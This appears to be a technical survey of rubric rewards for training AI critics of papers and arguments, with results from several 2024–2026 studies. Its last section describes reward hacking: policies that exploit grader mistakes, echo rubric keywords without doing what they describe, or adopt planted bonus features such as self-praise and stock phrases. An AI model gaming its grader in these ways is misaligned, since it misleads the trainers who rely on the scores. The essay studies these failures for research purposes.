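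Hard constraints also make some grading mistakes more harmful. Suppose eight critiques all deserve 0.8, but the grader wrongly decides that one of them breaks a constraint. That critique gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. This mistake is less likely with constraints that code can check than with ones that need judgement.

#### When a critique is unclear

LMCA's loss has a different kind of cut-off. When clarity is below 0.5, the loss ignores every score except clarity and the overall score. Cooper and colleagues use this rule only to compare raters, as do Dhoot and colleagues.

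Copying the rule directly into a reward would give muddled critiques too much credit. One with a clarity of 0.45 and an overall score of 0.05 would get their average, 0.25, which is five times the nitpick's product. It would be better to give unclear critiques zero or to multiply the whole reward by clarity. Either change would limit the credit a vague critique gets when the grader reads a strong argument into it.

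### Weighting items by what they reveal

The formulas so far require someone to decide how much each item counts. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, instead models what each verdict indicates about overall quality. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compute rewards.

Each item has two parameters. Its difficulty, *b*, is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of meeting the item. Its discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply that chance rises with quality around this point. An item that good and bad texts meet almost equally often has low discrimination. For a text of quality *z*, the chance of meeting item *j* is

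$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The reward is the *z* that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior belief that quality follows a bell curve around 0. A small network predicts *a* and *b* from the prompt and the wording of the item. It keeps learning from new verdicts during training, since items become easier as the policy improves.

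Suppose a checklist for critiques has an easy item (no padding, *b* = −1), a medium one (no false claims, *b* = 0) and a hard one (gives a case that works, *b* = 1). All three have a discrimination of 1, and the prior has a standard deviation of 1.

| Items met | Share of items | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 1/3 | −0.34 |
| Gives a case that works | 1/3 | −0.25 |
| No padding, no false claims | 2/3 | +0.34 |
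| No false claims, gives a case that works | 2/3 | +0.25 |

Among critiques that meet one item, the one that meets the hard item ranks highest. Among critiques that meet two, those that meet the hard item rank lower, because failing an easy item is surprising in an otherwise good text and counts heavily against it. A clean critique without a working case therefore beats a padded critique with one, which few people looking for good criticism would want.

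The method measures how informative a verdict is, not how important the item is. It assumes all items reflect a single underlying quality. Yazdani and colleagues limit their claims to rubrics where this holds, and suggest modelling several qualities when a rubric contains trade-offs. Critiques often contain them, as the nitpick shows. If most items on a checklist concern accuracy and presentation, the estimated quality will probably reflect mostly those two. An item on importance could then get a low discrimination and count for less than in a plain sum.

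Item response scoring has given fairly good results for answers. Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of prompts, mostly medical and scientific, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. The model's average share of the available rubric points rose from 70.0% to 73.8% with the ordinary weighted sum and to 75.5% with item response scoring, even though the evaluation used the weighted sum. In the medical and science sets, item response scoring beat the weighted sum by 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points on the harder items.

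The advantage disappeared with other starting models. In the share of items met, item response scoring was 0.2 points worse than the weighted sum for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points better for Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition also had only one training run, so part of the gain for the 4B model may be chance.

The savings in grading may be more useful. Because the model estimates how informative each item would be, a trainer can grade only the most informative ones. Using half of the items, Qwen3.5-4B scored within 0.1 points of the ordinary method using all of them, and training steps on the medical and science prompts took 24% to 29% less time.

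### Ties

Coarse checklists are prone to the ties that give GRPO no training signal. For example, four equally weighted yes-or-no items allow only five totals.

Many items also fail to separate the texts in a group. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52% to 81% of items, depending on the prompts and the model, got the same verdict for every response in a group. If this happened independently for each item on a four-item checklist, the responses in 7% to 42% of groups would get identical verdicts on the whole checklist. These measurements are for answers, so the figures for critiques could be quite different.

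Uneven weights are the simplest way to reduce ties between critiques. Four items with Gunjal and colleagues' weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 allow 14 different totals, instead of the five that equal weights allow. But if the weights are arbitrary, the ranking of critiques that would otherwise tie is arbitrary too.

Partial credit increases the number of possible totals and separates an objection that half works from one that fails completely. Yu and colleagues let their grader give 0, 0.5 or 1 on items that need judgement, so four equally weighted items of this kind would have nine possible totals. Intermediate levels are harder to grade, though. On Rao and Callison-Burch's set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no item about factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded items, where it was usually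 within one step of the reference level. The items also covered different qualities, so the scale may not be the only reason for the gap.

Yu and colleagues also stretch near-identical scores on an item before adding the items up. If every response in a group scores above a set threshold, they spread the scores from 0.5 to 1, so that 0.90, 0.92 and 0.98 become 0.50, 0.625 and 1. This makes sense when a program scores a transcription against the correct text, because 0.98 then means fewer mistakes than 0.90. For critiques, it could turn a meaningless difference of 0.03 in clarity into a difference of 0.5, enough to outweigh a real difference in strength.

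Item response scoring can give different scores to texts that meet different items but the same number of them. Yazdani and colleagues report that it produces 2% to 58% fewer tied pairs than rubric points do. Texts with identical verdicts on every item still get the same score, so a group made up entirely of such texts has no effect on the policy.

A tie is sometimes the right outcome. If all eight critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument claim that the first premise contains an "ought", they all fail for the same reason, and breaking the tie would reward the best-written version of a worthless objection.

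## What training on these rewards has achieved

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic of computer code that OpenAI trained on human preferences instead of rubrics. Contractors inserted bugs into code and compared critiques of it. OpenAI trained a reward model on their comparisons, then trained the critic on the reward model's scores. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but critics that listed more problems both found more real bugs and reported more bugs that didn't exist. Later projects moved from code to research papers and replaced the preference model with graders, classifiers and rubrics. Papers are easy to collect, but they have no inserted bugs to check a critique against.

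### Gains with the training grader

Among published training runs, *ActReview* comes closest to the method described so far. It trained a critic from the small open model Qwen3-8B-Base, first to imitate the rewritten review comments and then with GRPO on the paper-specific rubrics.

The benchmark consists of 1,000 weaknesses that real reviewers raised and that the authors answered with a concrete revision. The critic gets the full paper and the type of weakness, and writes a diagnosis. In a separate task, it gets a diagnosis and suggests how to revise the paper. On rubrics of the same kind as in training, again graded by GPT-5.4, the small model's diagnoses scored an average of 0.59 after imitation training alone and 0.65 after reinforcement learning. GPT-5.1, a much larger model with no special training for the task, scored 0.52.

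Reinforcement learning also reduced the critic's average number of claims per diagnosis from 1.74 to 1.24, compared with 1.37 in the reference comments and 2.84 for GPT-5.1. This is an improvement only if the critic dropped its worse claims, which can't be determined from the count alone.

*ActReview* lists specificity among the qualities that improved, but in its own results the automatic specificity score fell from 0.96 to 0.57. The measure adds one point for each mention of a section, table or figure, half a point for each different acronym, and 0.3 points for each number. A false objection to Table 2 gets as many points as a true one, so the fall is weak evidence that the critiques got worse.

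The most useful experiment for a trainer compared three rewards for the same starting model: a direct rating by a model judge, a fixed rubric for all papers, and the paper-specific rubrics. GPT-5.4 scored the results.

| Training | Diagnosis: technical accuracy | Diagnosis: overall | Suggestion: actionability | Suggestion: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
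| Then GRPO with a fixed rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Then GRPO with a direct rating | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Then GRPO with paper-specific rubrics | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

Writing criteria down did not help by itself, as training on the fixed rubric brought no measurable improvement over imitation alone. Three of the four differences are below two points, which *ActReview* treats as too small to be reliable. This is surprising because the rubric included technical accuracy, actionability and overall quality, the same qualities GPT-5.4 judged afterwards. It is also unclear why the direct rating did so much better, since it too relied on general criteria.

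The result is more striking because the grader with the fixed rubric had excerpts from the paper, while the grader with the specific rubric had only the requirement and the critic's output. A requirement that described the paper's flaw was apparently more useful than excerpts from the paper.

The lead of 2.7 to 5.2 points over the direct rating may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-5.4 wrote the specific rubrics, applied them during training and judged the comparison. A critic that learned to match GPT-5.4's judgments about what is wrong with machine-learning papers would do well in this comparison, whether or not those judgments were correct.

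### Gains with human experts

Independent reviewers read 50 papers from 2025 and 2026, without seeing the original reviews or rebuttals, to provide a new test for the critic. They found 175 weaknesses and specified what a good revision would have to achieve. Two annotators then gave each diagnosis and its suggestion a joint score from 0 to 2, without knowing which model had written them.

| Quality | Before reinforcement learning | After | GPT-5.1 |
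|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness is real | 1.67 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| The comment is technically correct | 1.61 | 1.66 | 1.64 |
| The suggested revision is sufficient | 1.51 | 1.70 | 1.23 |
| The comment is useful to an author | 1.61 | 1.68 | 1.34 |

Reinforcement learning mainly improved the critic's advice. Scores in the first two rows, which come closest to measuring correctness, hardly changed. The critic had little room to improve in the first row because it already scored near the top of the scale and had been told what type of weakness to look for.

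A count of errors gives the same impression. Before reinforcement learning, 51 of the 175 comments contained a technical error, and afterwards 49 did. Severe errors fell from 17 to 11, compared with 12 for GPT-5.1, but differences of this size could be due to chance. The trained critic's most common error was to present one possible revision as strictly necessary. It did this in 30 comments and GPT-5.1 in 10. The critic had already done this in 34 comments after imitation alone, so reinforcement learning did not cause the problem.

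Another human evaluation, on 100 weaknesses from the benchmark, was more favourable. After training, the share of outputs that were both scientifically valid and concrete enough to carry out rose from 61% to 74%, compared with 55% for GPT-5.1. Among outputs with concrete advice, the share with technically invalid advice fell from 20% to 10%. For GPT-5.1 it was 18%, or 11% when the model had to use the trained critic's format. The average rating for whether the diagnosed weakness was real again rose by only 0.01, from 1.71 to 1.72.

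The rubrics may explain why the advice improved more than the diagnoses. A rubric for a suggestion requires details such as a particular experiment, a measure and a place in the paper, so the model can learn that authors need them. Judging whether a weakness is real requires understanding the paper, which an 8-billion-parameter model is perhaps less likely to learn to do from a few thousand rubrics.

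Annotators also compared the trained critic with other systems on 200 weaknesses. The critic's score is the percentage of comparisons it won, with a tie counted as half a win, so 50 means the two systems were equally good. Against DeepReviewer-14B, a model specialised in reviewing papers, the critic scored 72.8 for its diagnoses overall and 71.9 for its suggestions. Part of this lead is because DeepReviewer had not trained for this exact task. Against GPT-5.1, the critic scored 55.1 for diagnoses and 56.8 for suggestions. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is up to about 7 points, so the GPT-5.1 results are compatible with no difference.

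On technical accuracy, the scores against GPT-5.1 were 49.6 and 51.3. *ActReview* therefore lists deeper technical judgement as future work. Matching GPT-5.1 is still a good result for a model this small, but more than a quarter of its comments in the other test contained technical errors.

#### A second model grader

Because GPT-5.4 had so many roles in the project, the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with Claude, which had no part in the training. Claude gave the trained critic's diagnoses 72.9 against DeepReviewer-14B, close to GPT-5.4's 73.6 and the annotators' 72.8 on the same cases. On individual diagnoses, Claude agreed with the annotators about the overall winner 82% of the time, and GPT-5.4 81%.

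This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.4 was simply favouring its own student. It doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the rubric reward, because Claude compared the finished critic with other systems and not with the version before reinforcement learning. The critic's lead over DeepReviewer-14B could have come from imitation. Apart from GPT-5.4's judgments, only the human ratings compare the critic before and after reinforcement learning.

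#### When the authors' answer was poor

The rubrics came partly from rebuttals, so the critic might have learned only to suggest what authors tend to offer. The researchers examined 50 cases in which the authors' response was incomplete or inadequate. The critic's suggestion went further than the authors' response in 46% of cases and took a better approach in another 20%. In 6%, it suggested something that neither the paper nor the reviewer's concern supported. In the other 28%, it followed the authors' response, which the annotators had judged sufficient after all.

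In one of these cases, a reviewer doubted that a method for classifying a model's uncertainty was new or that its categories were useful. The authors promised to explain their motivation better. The trained critic instead suggested comparing the method with a standard one, removing a component to measure its contribution, and testing whether the categories provide different information. Unlike a clearer explanation, these experiments could show that the reviewer was right.

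### Papers without the weakness

A critic that always finds something wrong is of limited use, since readers can learn little from its objections about whether a position is sound. The critic in *ActReview* can answer "None", but its training included no examples of that answer because every prompt named a weakness that a reviewer had raised. The researchers tested whether it would answer "None" on 360 pairs, each matching a paper with a type of weakness that neither the paper's reviewers nor GPT-5.4 had found in it.

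| Model | Answered "None" when the weakness was absent | Answered "None" when a reviewer had raised it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.7% | 3.3% |
| Critic after imitation | 71.4% | 3.8% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 4.6% |

GPT-5.1 made up a weakness in more than two thirds of the cases. All the models had the same instruction to answer "None" when appropriate.

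Most of the trained critic's advantage came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added 6.9 percentage points, about 25 of the 360 cases. *ActReview* attributes that gain to the hard constraints, which give no reward to a critique that invents a detail or names the wrong type of weakness. The effect would have to be indirect, because "None" would have met hardly any of a rubric's requirements in training, so the reward gave the critic no direct reason to use it.

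The cases were also fairly easy. The researchers preferred types of weakness from categories in which reviewers had raised nothing, so a critic seldom had to tell an absent weakness from a similar one that was present. One author checked 29 of GPT-5.4's decisions and agreed with 27. The trained critic still invented a weakness in 78 of the 360 cases.

### Reviewers trained with looser rewards

Other projects have trained models to write complete reviews, using rewards that do not depend on a list of the paper's flaws. *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combined a rating reward with a model's preferences. *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026) extended the reward of an earlier system, REMOR. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained an agent that takes notes as it reads a paper.

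| System | What earns reward | Tests whether a criticism is true? | Tests whether it is important? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReviewRL | A rating close to the human average; the right format; a model's preference for the review over a reference review | Partly, since the model considers factual accuracy among six qualities | No |
| REMOR | Coverage of eight aspects, such as methods, results, praise and criticism; word overlap with the paper | No | No |
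| REM-CTX | REMOR's scores; agreement with notes on figures and novelty; reasoning before the review | Only whether it agrees with the notes | No |
| ProReviewer | Valid actions; a complete review; a rating close to the human average; technical depth; grounding in the paper | No | Slightly, through technical depth |

#### Matching the rating

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Reinforce++, an alternative to GRPO. Half of the reward depends on the review's format and on how close its numerical rating is to the human reviewers' average. The other half is 1 if a 14-billion-parameter judge prefers the review to a reference review, and 0 otherwise. A review with the right rating and worthless objections can therefore earn up to half the maximum reward, as much as an excellent review with a rating that is far off.

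Training raised the rank correlation between the ratings and the human averages from 0.34 to 0.63 on 472 papers. However, training without the judge's half of the reward did not improve the text of the reviews. The table shows scores from 1 to 5 given by Llama-3.3-70B, which was not the training judge.

| Training | Correct claims | Analytical depth | Actionable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.18 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
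| Then reinforcement learning without the judge | 4.17 | 3.96 | 3.90 |
| Then reinforcement learning with the judge | 4.52 | 4.18 | 4.12 |

A model can learn to predict a paper's rating without learning to criticise the paper. The answer key that records only whether Aunt Dahlia's argument fails has the same problem.

An independent model judge measured a gain of 0.34 in correct claims, which is large for this scale. Zeng and colleagues did not confirm the gain with human experts, though. Training also made the outputs longer at first, and a model judge can mistake detail for accuracy.

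#### Covering the right topics

REMOR's reward combines classifier estimates of how much a review discusses each aspect with a measure of its word overlap with the manuscript. One aspect is "importance and relevance", but the score reflects whether the review addresses that topic, not whether its objections are important. A review could therefore score well for covering the methods, results and presentation even if it were wrong about all three.

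Taechoyotin and Acuna add rewards for agreeing with two sets of notes written by other models, one describing the figures and one assessing how new the work is. For each set, a classifier picks out the sentences in the review that concern the notes, and the reward is the share of those sentences that do not contradict the notes. A review that ignores the notes gets 0. These rewards come closer to testing truth than coverage rewards do, but they penalise a reviewer who correctly disagrees with the notes. The classifiers are also rather inaccurate, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.69 for figures and 0.66 for novelty.

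After training on this reward, Qwen3-8B had a higher total coverage score than REMOR and several systems built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model. The same nine scores were used for both training and evaluation, so this is a gain on the training reward itself. The Sonnet systems did better on several individual aspects, including criticism. During training, the criticism score tended to fall as praise or agreement with the novelty notes rose, and a critic rewarded for both praise and criticism can raise its total score while criticising less.

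#### Depth and grounding

Fang and colleagues use rewards that look more like a rubric for critiques. Their agent, built on Qwen3-8B, reads a paper section by section and records claims, questions and notes in a log. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log. A model judge scores the review for technical depth and grounding, which means pointing to a specific part of the paper and a specific issue.

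Neither score requires the issue to exist. In the version of the rubric used for evaluation, a review gets the top mark for technical depth if it engages with the methods and explains why something is a problem, so an objection based on a misread table can still earn that mark.

Three model graders that had no part in the training gave the agent's reviews an average score of 0.19 out of 1 before reinforcement learning and 0.57 after it. Much of this gain came from learning the format, as the share of reviews in a valid format rose from 29.2% to 98.7%. Among the valid reviews, the average score rose from 0.43 to 0.58. If the agent had learned only the format, its overall score would have been about 0.43, so better reviews account for roughly two fifths of the gain. The score includes a term for matching human ratings, so even that share does not reflect the quality of the critiques alone.

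Five people who had reviewed for AI conferences then compared the agent's reviews with those of six other systems on 50 papers. They preferred the agent to every other system on actionability, grounding and technical depth. The margins were generally largest on grounding and depth, the two qualities that training rewarded. The experts therefore agreed with the models that the agent's reviews had these two qualities. They did not judge correctness or compare the agent with its version from before reinforcement learning.

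In a separate audit of correctness, two expert reviewers traced 120 strengths and weaknesses back through the log to the paper. For 84.2%, the log supported the point and represented the paper accurately. Most of the failures began when the agent took notes, for example when it read a number from the wrong row of a table. The audit does not show whether the accurate points were important.

#### Errors with a known answer

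Fang and colleagues also ran a test that, like CriticGPT's, used deliberately inserted errors. Each of 115 papers had three altered versions, each with an exaggerated finding, a changed result or a conclusion that no longer followed. An error counted as detected only if the review listed it as a weakness.

| System | Base model | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer, imitation only | Qwen3-8B | 2% |
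| DeepReview, imitation only | Qwen3-8B | 5% |
| ReviewRL, rebuilt with the new agent's rewards | Qwen3-8B | 17% |
| AI-Scientist-v2, prompting only | Qwen3.5-397B | 21% |
| The new agent | Qwen3-8B | 27% |

The rebuilt version of ReviewRL does not test the reward used in Zeng and colleagues' system of the same name. It detected more than three times as many errors as either system trained only by imitation on the same papers. This suggests that rewards for depth and grounding can help a model find real errors, even though they do not measure truth. The systems also differ in other ways, so the rewards may not be the cause. The agent had the same rewards as the rebuilt system, so something else must explain its further lead.

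A detection rate of 27% is still low. The researchers examined 50 altered conclusions that the agent had not reported. In 44% of these cases, the agent had noticed the problem and recorded it in its log, but left it out of the review. It needed better judgement about which objections mattered, and almost nothing in its reward trained that judgement.

### Critics trained with an answer key

*ENGRICH*, which rewards critiques that compare two answers, provides a cleaner test of whether rubric rewards improve more than rubric scores. Its benchmarks record which answer is better, so a critic's score there depends on its choices rather than on a grader's opinion of its critiques. The version whose rubric writer kept learning scored about three points higher than a version trained only on right-or-wrong labels. This modest gain shows that the critiques led to better choices, but not that their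 reasons were sound, because a critic can choose the right answer for a bad reason.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic without a rubric. The critic comments on another model's solutions to problems with known answers, such as mathematics problems. In the first stage of training, the critic is rewarded for correctly judging whether a solution is right. In the second stage, the other model revises its solution after reading the critique, and the critic is also rewarded if the revised answer is correct.

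Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 as 398. A critique points out a mistake in the addition, and the model changes its answer to 408. The new answer matches the answer key, so the critique gets credit. Nobody has to decide in advance what a good critique would contain, and a grader's taste in critiques doesn't affect the credit.

This depends entirely on knowing that the answer is 408. If someone who defends approval voting reads critique B and drops the claim that voters never have to vote strategically, there is no answer key for checking whether the argument is now better. A trainer could ask a model to compare the two versions, but that would bring back the grader that *Critique-RL* avoids. Rewarding critiques that persuade the defender to revise could also reward bad objections, since people and models can give up true claims in response to them.

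No published study seems to have trained a critic of philosophical arguments, or of arguments about AI alignment, on rubric rewards. The closest results are for critiques of machine-learning papers, where an experiment can often settle a disagreement. The critic in *ActReview* is also always told what type of weakness to look for, whereas a critic of an argument usually has to find the weakest point itself.

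## How a critic can exploit the grader's mistakes

A critic's reward depends on the grader's verdicts, even when those verdicts are wrong. Suppose a study reports that a breathing exercise lowers blood pressure. The researchers recruited 60 people with high readings, taught them the exercise, and found that their average reading was lower eight weeks later. They had no control group, and people picked for an unusually high reading tend to have a lower one next time, even without the exercise. A rubric for critiques of this study might include the item "names the missing control group and explains why the main claim fails without it".

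A critic could raise its score in two ways without improving its criticism. It could write only that the study has no control group, and the grader might not notice that the explanation required by the rubric item is missing. Or it could meet the item in full and add several false objections that no item penalises. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) call the first problem verifier failure and the second a rubric-design limitation. A more accurate grader helps only with verifier failure, and they found that training could make answers worse overall even when a strong grader applied the rubric.

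### When a mistake becomes a reward hack

Both problems can lead to reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it by splitting the grader's score for a text into three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here *r*_true is the real quality of the text, *B* is the credit it gets from the grader's biases, and *ε* is random error. Reward hacking occurs when the average *B* rises during training and the average *r*_true does not.

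If the grader has a bias that favours some critiques over others, training pushes the critic towards the favoured kind. For example, if the grader credits the control-group item only for critiques that contain the words "control group", the critic will use those words more often. Random errors slow training but do not push the critic in any consistent direction.

A critic can exploit the grader's mistakes without seeing the rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the policy saw only the question. It wrote 16 answers to each one, and training reinforced those that scored well. Shan and Shao describe policies that repeat a rubric's key words without doing what the words describe, for example by claiming to have ensured safety. They present this as their synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding.

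### How much of the new credit is false

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. The model wrote answers rather than critiques, but the reward was the usual weighted share of rubric items met. In each field, they trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, changing nothing else. Every 25 steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the model's answers to 300 test questions. The panel's verdicts did not affect training.

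The researchers wanted to know how much of what the policy had just learned to get credit for was real. Their exploitation rate looks only at items that the training grader credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

A made-up rubric for the blood-pressure study shows how this works.

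| Item | Weight | Grader at step 100 | Grader at step 125 | Panel members who accept it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing control group and explains why the main claim fails without it | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| States that people with a high first reading tend to have a lower one later | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Points out that the average leaves out 14 people who quit | 2 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |
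| Gives the section where each problem occurs | 1 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |

The new credits have a total weight of 8. The control-group item, which has a weight of 4, is the only one that every panel member rejects, so the exploitation rate is 4/8, or 50%. The item about people who quit does not count, because the grader had already credited it at step 100. The item about sections counts as a new credit but not as a false one, because one panel member accepts it. With a majority vote instead of unanimity, the rate would be 5/8, or 62.5%.

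The next table gives the results. Its agreement and false-credit columns come from a test on the untrained model's answers, with the panel's majority vote as the standard.

| Training grader | Field | Agreement with panel | False credits, as a share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
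| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, all three panel members rejected about two thirds of the newly credited weight. This was hard to predict from the test on untrained answers, where only about one medical verdict in ten was a false credit.

Even the starting rate of 39% looks high next to that figure, probably in part because the grader judges every unmet item again at each checkpoint. If it wrongly credits an item that it marked unmet the time before, that counts as a new credit. Part of the rate therefore reflects inconsistent grading rather than anything the policy has learned. The increase is also ambiguous, because once the policy runs out of real improvements, false credits make up a larger share of new credits even if their number doesn't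 rise.

Other measurements confirm that the policy had stopped improving. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's reward for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. The run's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450. The run with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.316 at step 450, barely below its peak. Training with the weak grader therefore helped at first and did harm only when it went on too long.

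Larger policies had the same problem. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each configuration had only one training run, but the results were similar at all three sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, so some of their improvement on HealthBench may have come from credit that a stronger grader would not have given.

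#### Whether the panel is right

It is less clear how many of GPT-OSS-120B's new credits were false. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using answers from older models. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the items experts judged met and those they judged unmet. A perfect score is 100.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
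|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel rejection | 80.5 | 80.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of its apparent mistakes may have been the panel's. GPT-4o-mini was only 3 to 7 points behind the individual panel members. A trainer who saw this table might have thought GPT-4o-mini was a slightly worse but much cheaper grader.

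Unanimity is also weaker evidence when the panel members have similar biases. *LitReview Arena* (2026), a study of AI-written literature reviews, found that two model judges agreed with each other at a rate above 0.7 on every quality it tested, even where they agreed poorly with experts. The paper attributes this to both models favouring fluent, well-formatted text and giving too little weight to whether the cited literature supported the claims. A panel with this bias could accept the same undeserved credits as the training grader, which would make the measured exploitation rate too low.

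### Three kinds of grading mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four main runs. For each, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the training grader and the panel, then wrote one sentence on why the training grader was wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three kinds. The study covered only answers, so the examples in this table are invented.

| Mistake | Share | Item | What the critique contains |
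|---|---|---|---|
| Credits an item that the text only partly meets | 36.0% | Names the missing control group and explains why the main claim fails without it | "The study has no control group." |
| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | States that people with a high first reading tend to have a lower one later | "The researchers recruited only people with high readings." |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | Points out that the average leaves out 14 people who quit | "With only 60 people, the sample is small." |

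Most of the partly met items required two things, and the text contained only one of them. This pattern accounted for 32.9% of all false credits. In another 21.1%, the text was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. For example, the grader might credit the item about the 14 people because the critique says the study should describe its participants better.

The kinds of mistake are hard to separate. The control-group example could easily count as treating implied content as stated, since that kind includes cases where a text makes a claim but omits the reason that the item requires. The exact shares therefore matter less than the general pattern, which is that the grader gives full credit for something close to what the item describes.

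Better instructions may not be an easy remedy, because the graders' prompt already told them to credit an item only if the text met every part of it, except for lists introduced by phrases such as "for example". Judging a whole rubric at once, as these graders did, doesn't seem to cause the mistakes either. When Mahmoud and colleagues had the graders judge each medical item separately, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

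GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both models and changed little during training.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared leading models' judgments with human verdicts and also found that the models accepted partial evidence as full. Their benchmark has 2,458 verdicts on research reports and records of coding work. The models made this mistake even though the benchmark left out items that combined several independent conditions. They also made the opposite mistake and demanded things the item did not require, such as particular wording.

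Graders can make the same kinds of mistake on different items. Peng and colleagues compared the items that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 got wrong on research reports, and found an average overlap of only 16.1%. A critic that has learned to exploit one grader may therefore fail with another, so a separate panel can detect this exploitation.

For critiques, these mistakes matter most when the grader credits an item without its difficult part. Any critic can write that a study has no control group. Explaining whether the missing control matters is harder, and an expert would judge the criticism's centrality and strength mostly by that explanation. If the grader credits the item without it, the critic isn't rewarded for learning to explain. Kim and colleagues told their scientists to do nearly the opposite and mark a criticism as incorrect if they had the slightest doubt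 about any aspect of its main point.

### Planting a bias in the grader

Ordinary training runs make it hard to tell which bias a policy has exploited, because graders have many biases and nobody can observe the true quality of each output. Wang and colleagues avoid this with CHERRL, a test environment in which they plant a known bias. One grader scores an output against the rubric. A second looks for a single feature, and the output gets a bonus if the feature is there:

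$$\text{training reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus (0 or 1)}$$

The policy trains on the total, but the researchers record the rubric score separately. If the total rises and the rubric score does not, the policy is only increasing its bonus. The rubric score is imperfect because a model assigns it, but it differed from ratings by two of the researchers by an average of only 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

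Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of four bonuses on each of two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical conversations. The bonuses rewarded particular words, a polite or reassuring tone, self-praise, and a fixed format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They dated the onset of exploitation to the step where the gap between the two scores had passed a threshold and the rewarded feature had become common among the highest-scoring outputs. Because the thresholds are arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most frequent result.

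| Prompts | What earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Reassuring closing remarks | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | A stock closing phrase ("feel free") | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
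| VerInstruct | Reassuring closing remarks | – | Not exploited |
| HealthBench | A fixed format | – | Not exploited |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad outputs during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. The ratio of 0.53 for self-praise means that the odds of finding it in a good output are about half the odds of finding it in a bad one. The policy mostly took longer to adopt features with lower ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good outputs, training reinforces it along with them, so the policy soon produces it more often and collects more bonuses. The pattern holds within each set of prompts, but it rests on only six runs. In the two runs without hacking, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to find in time.

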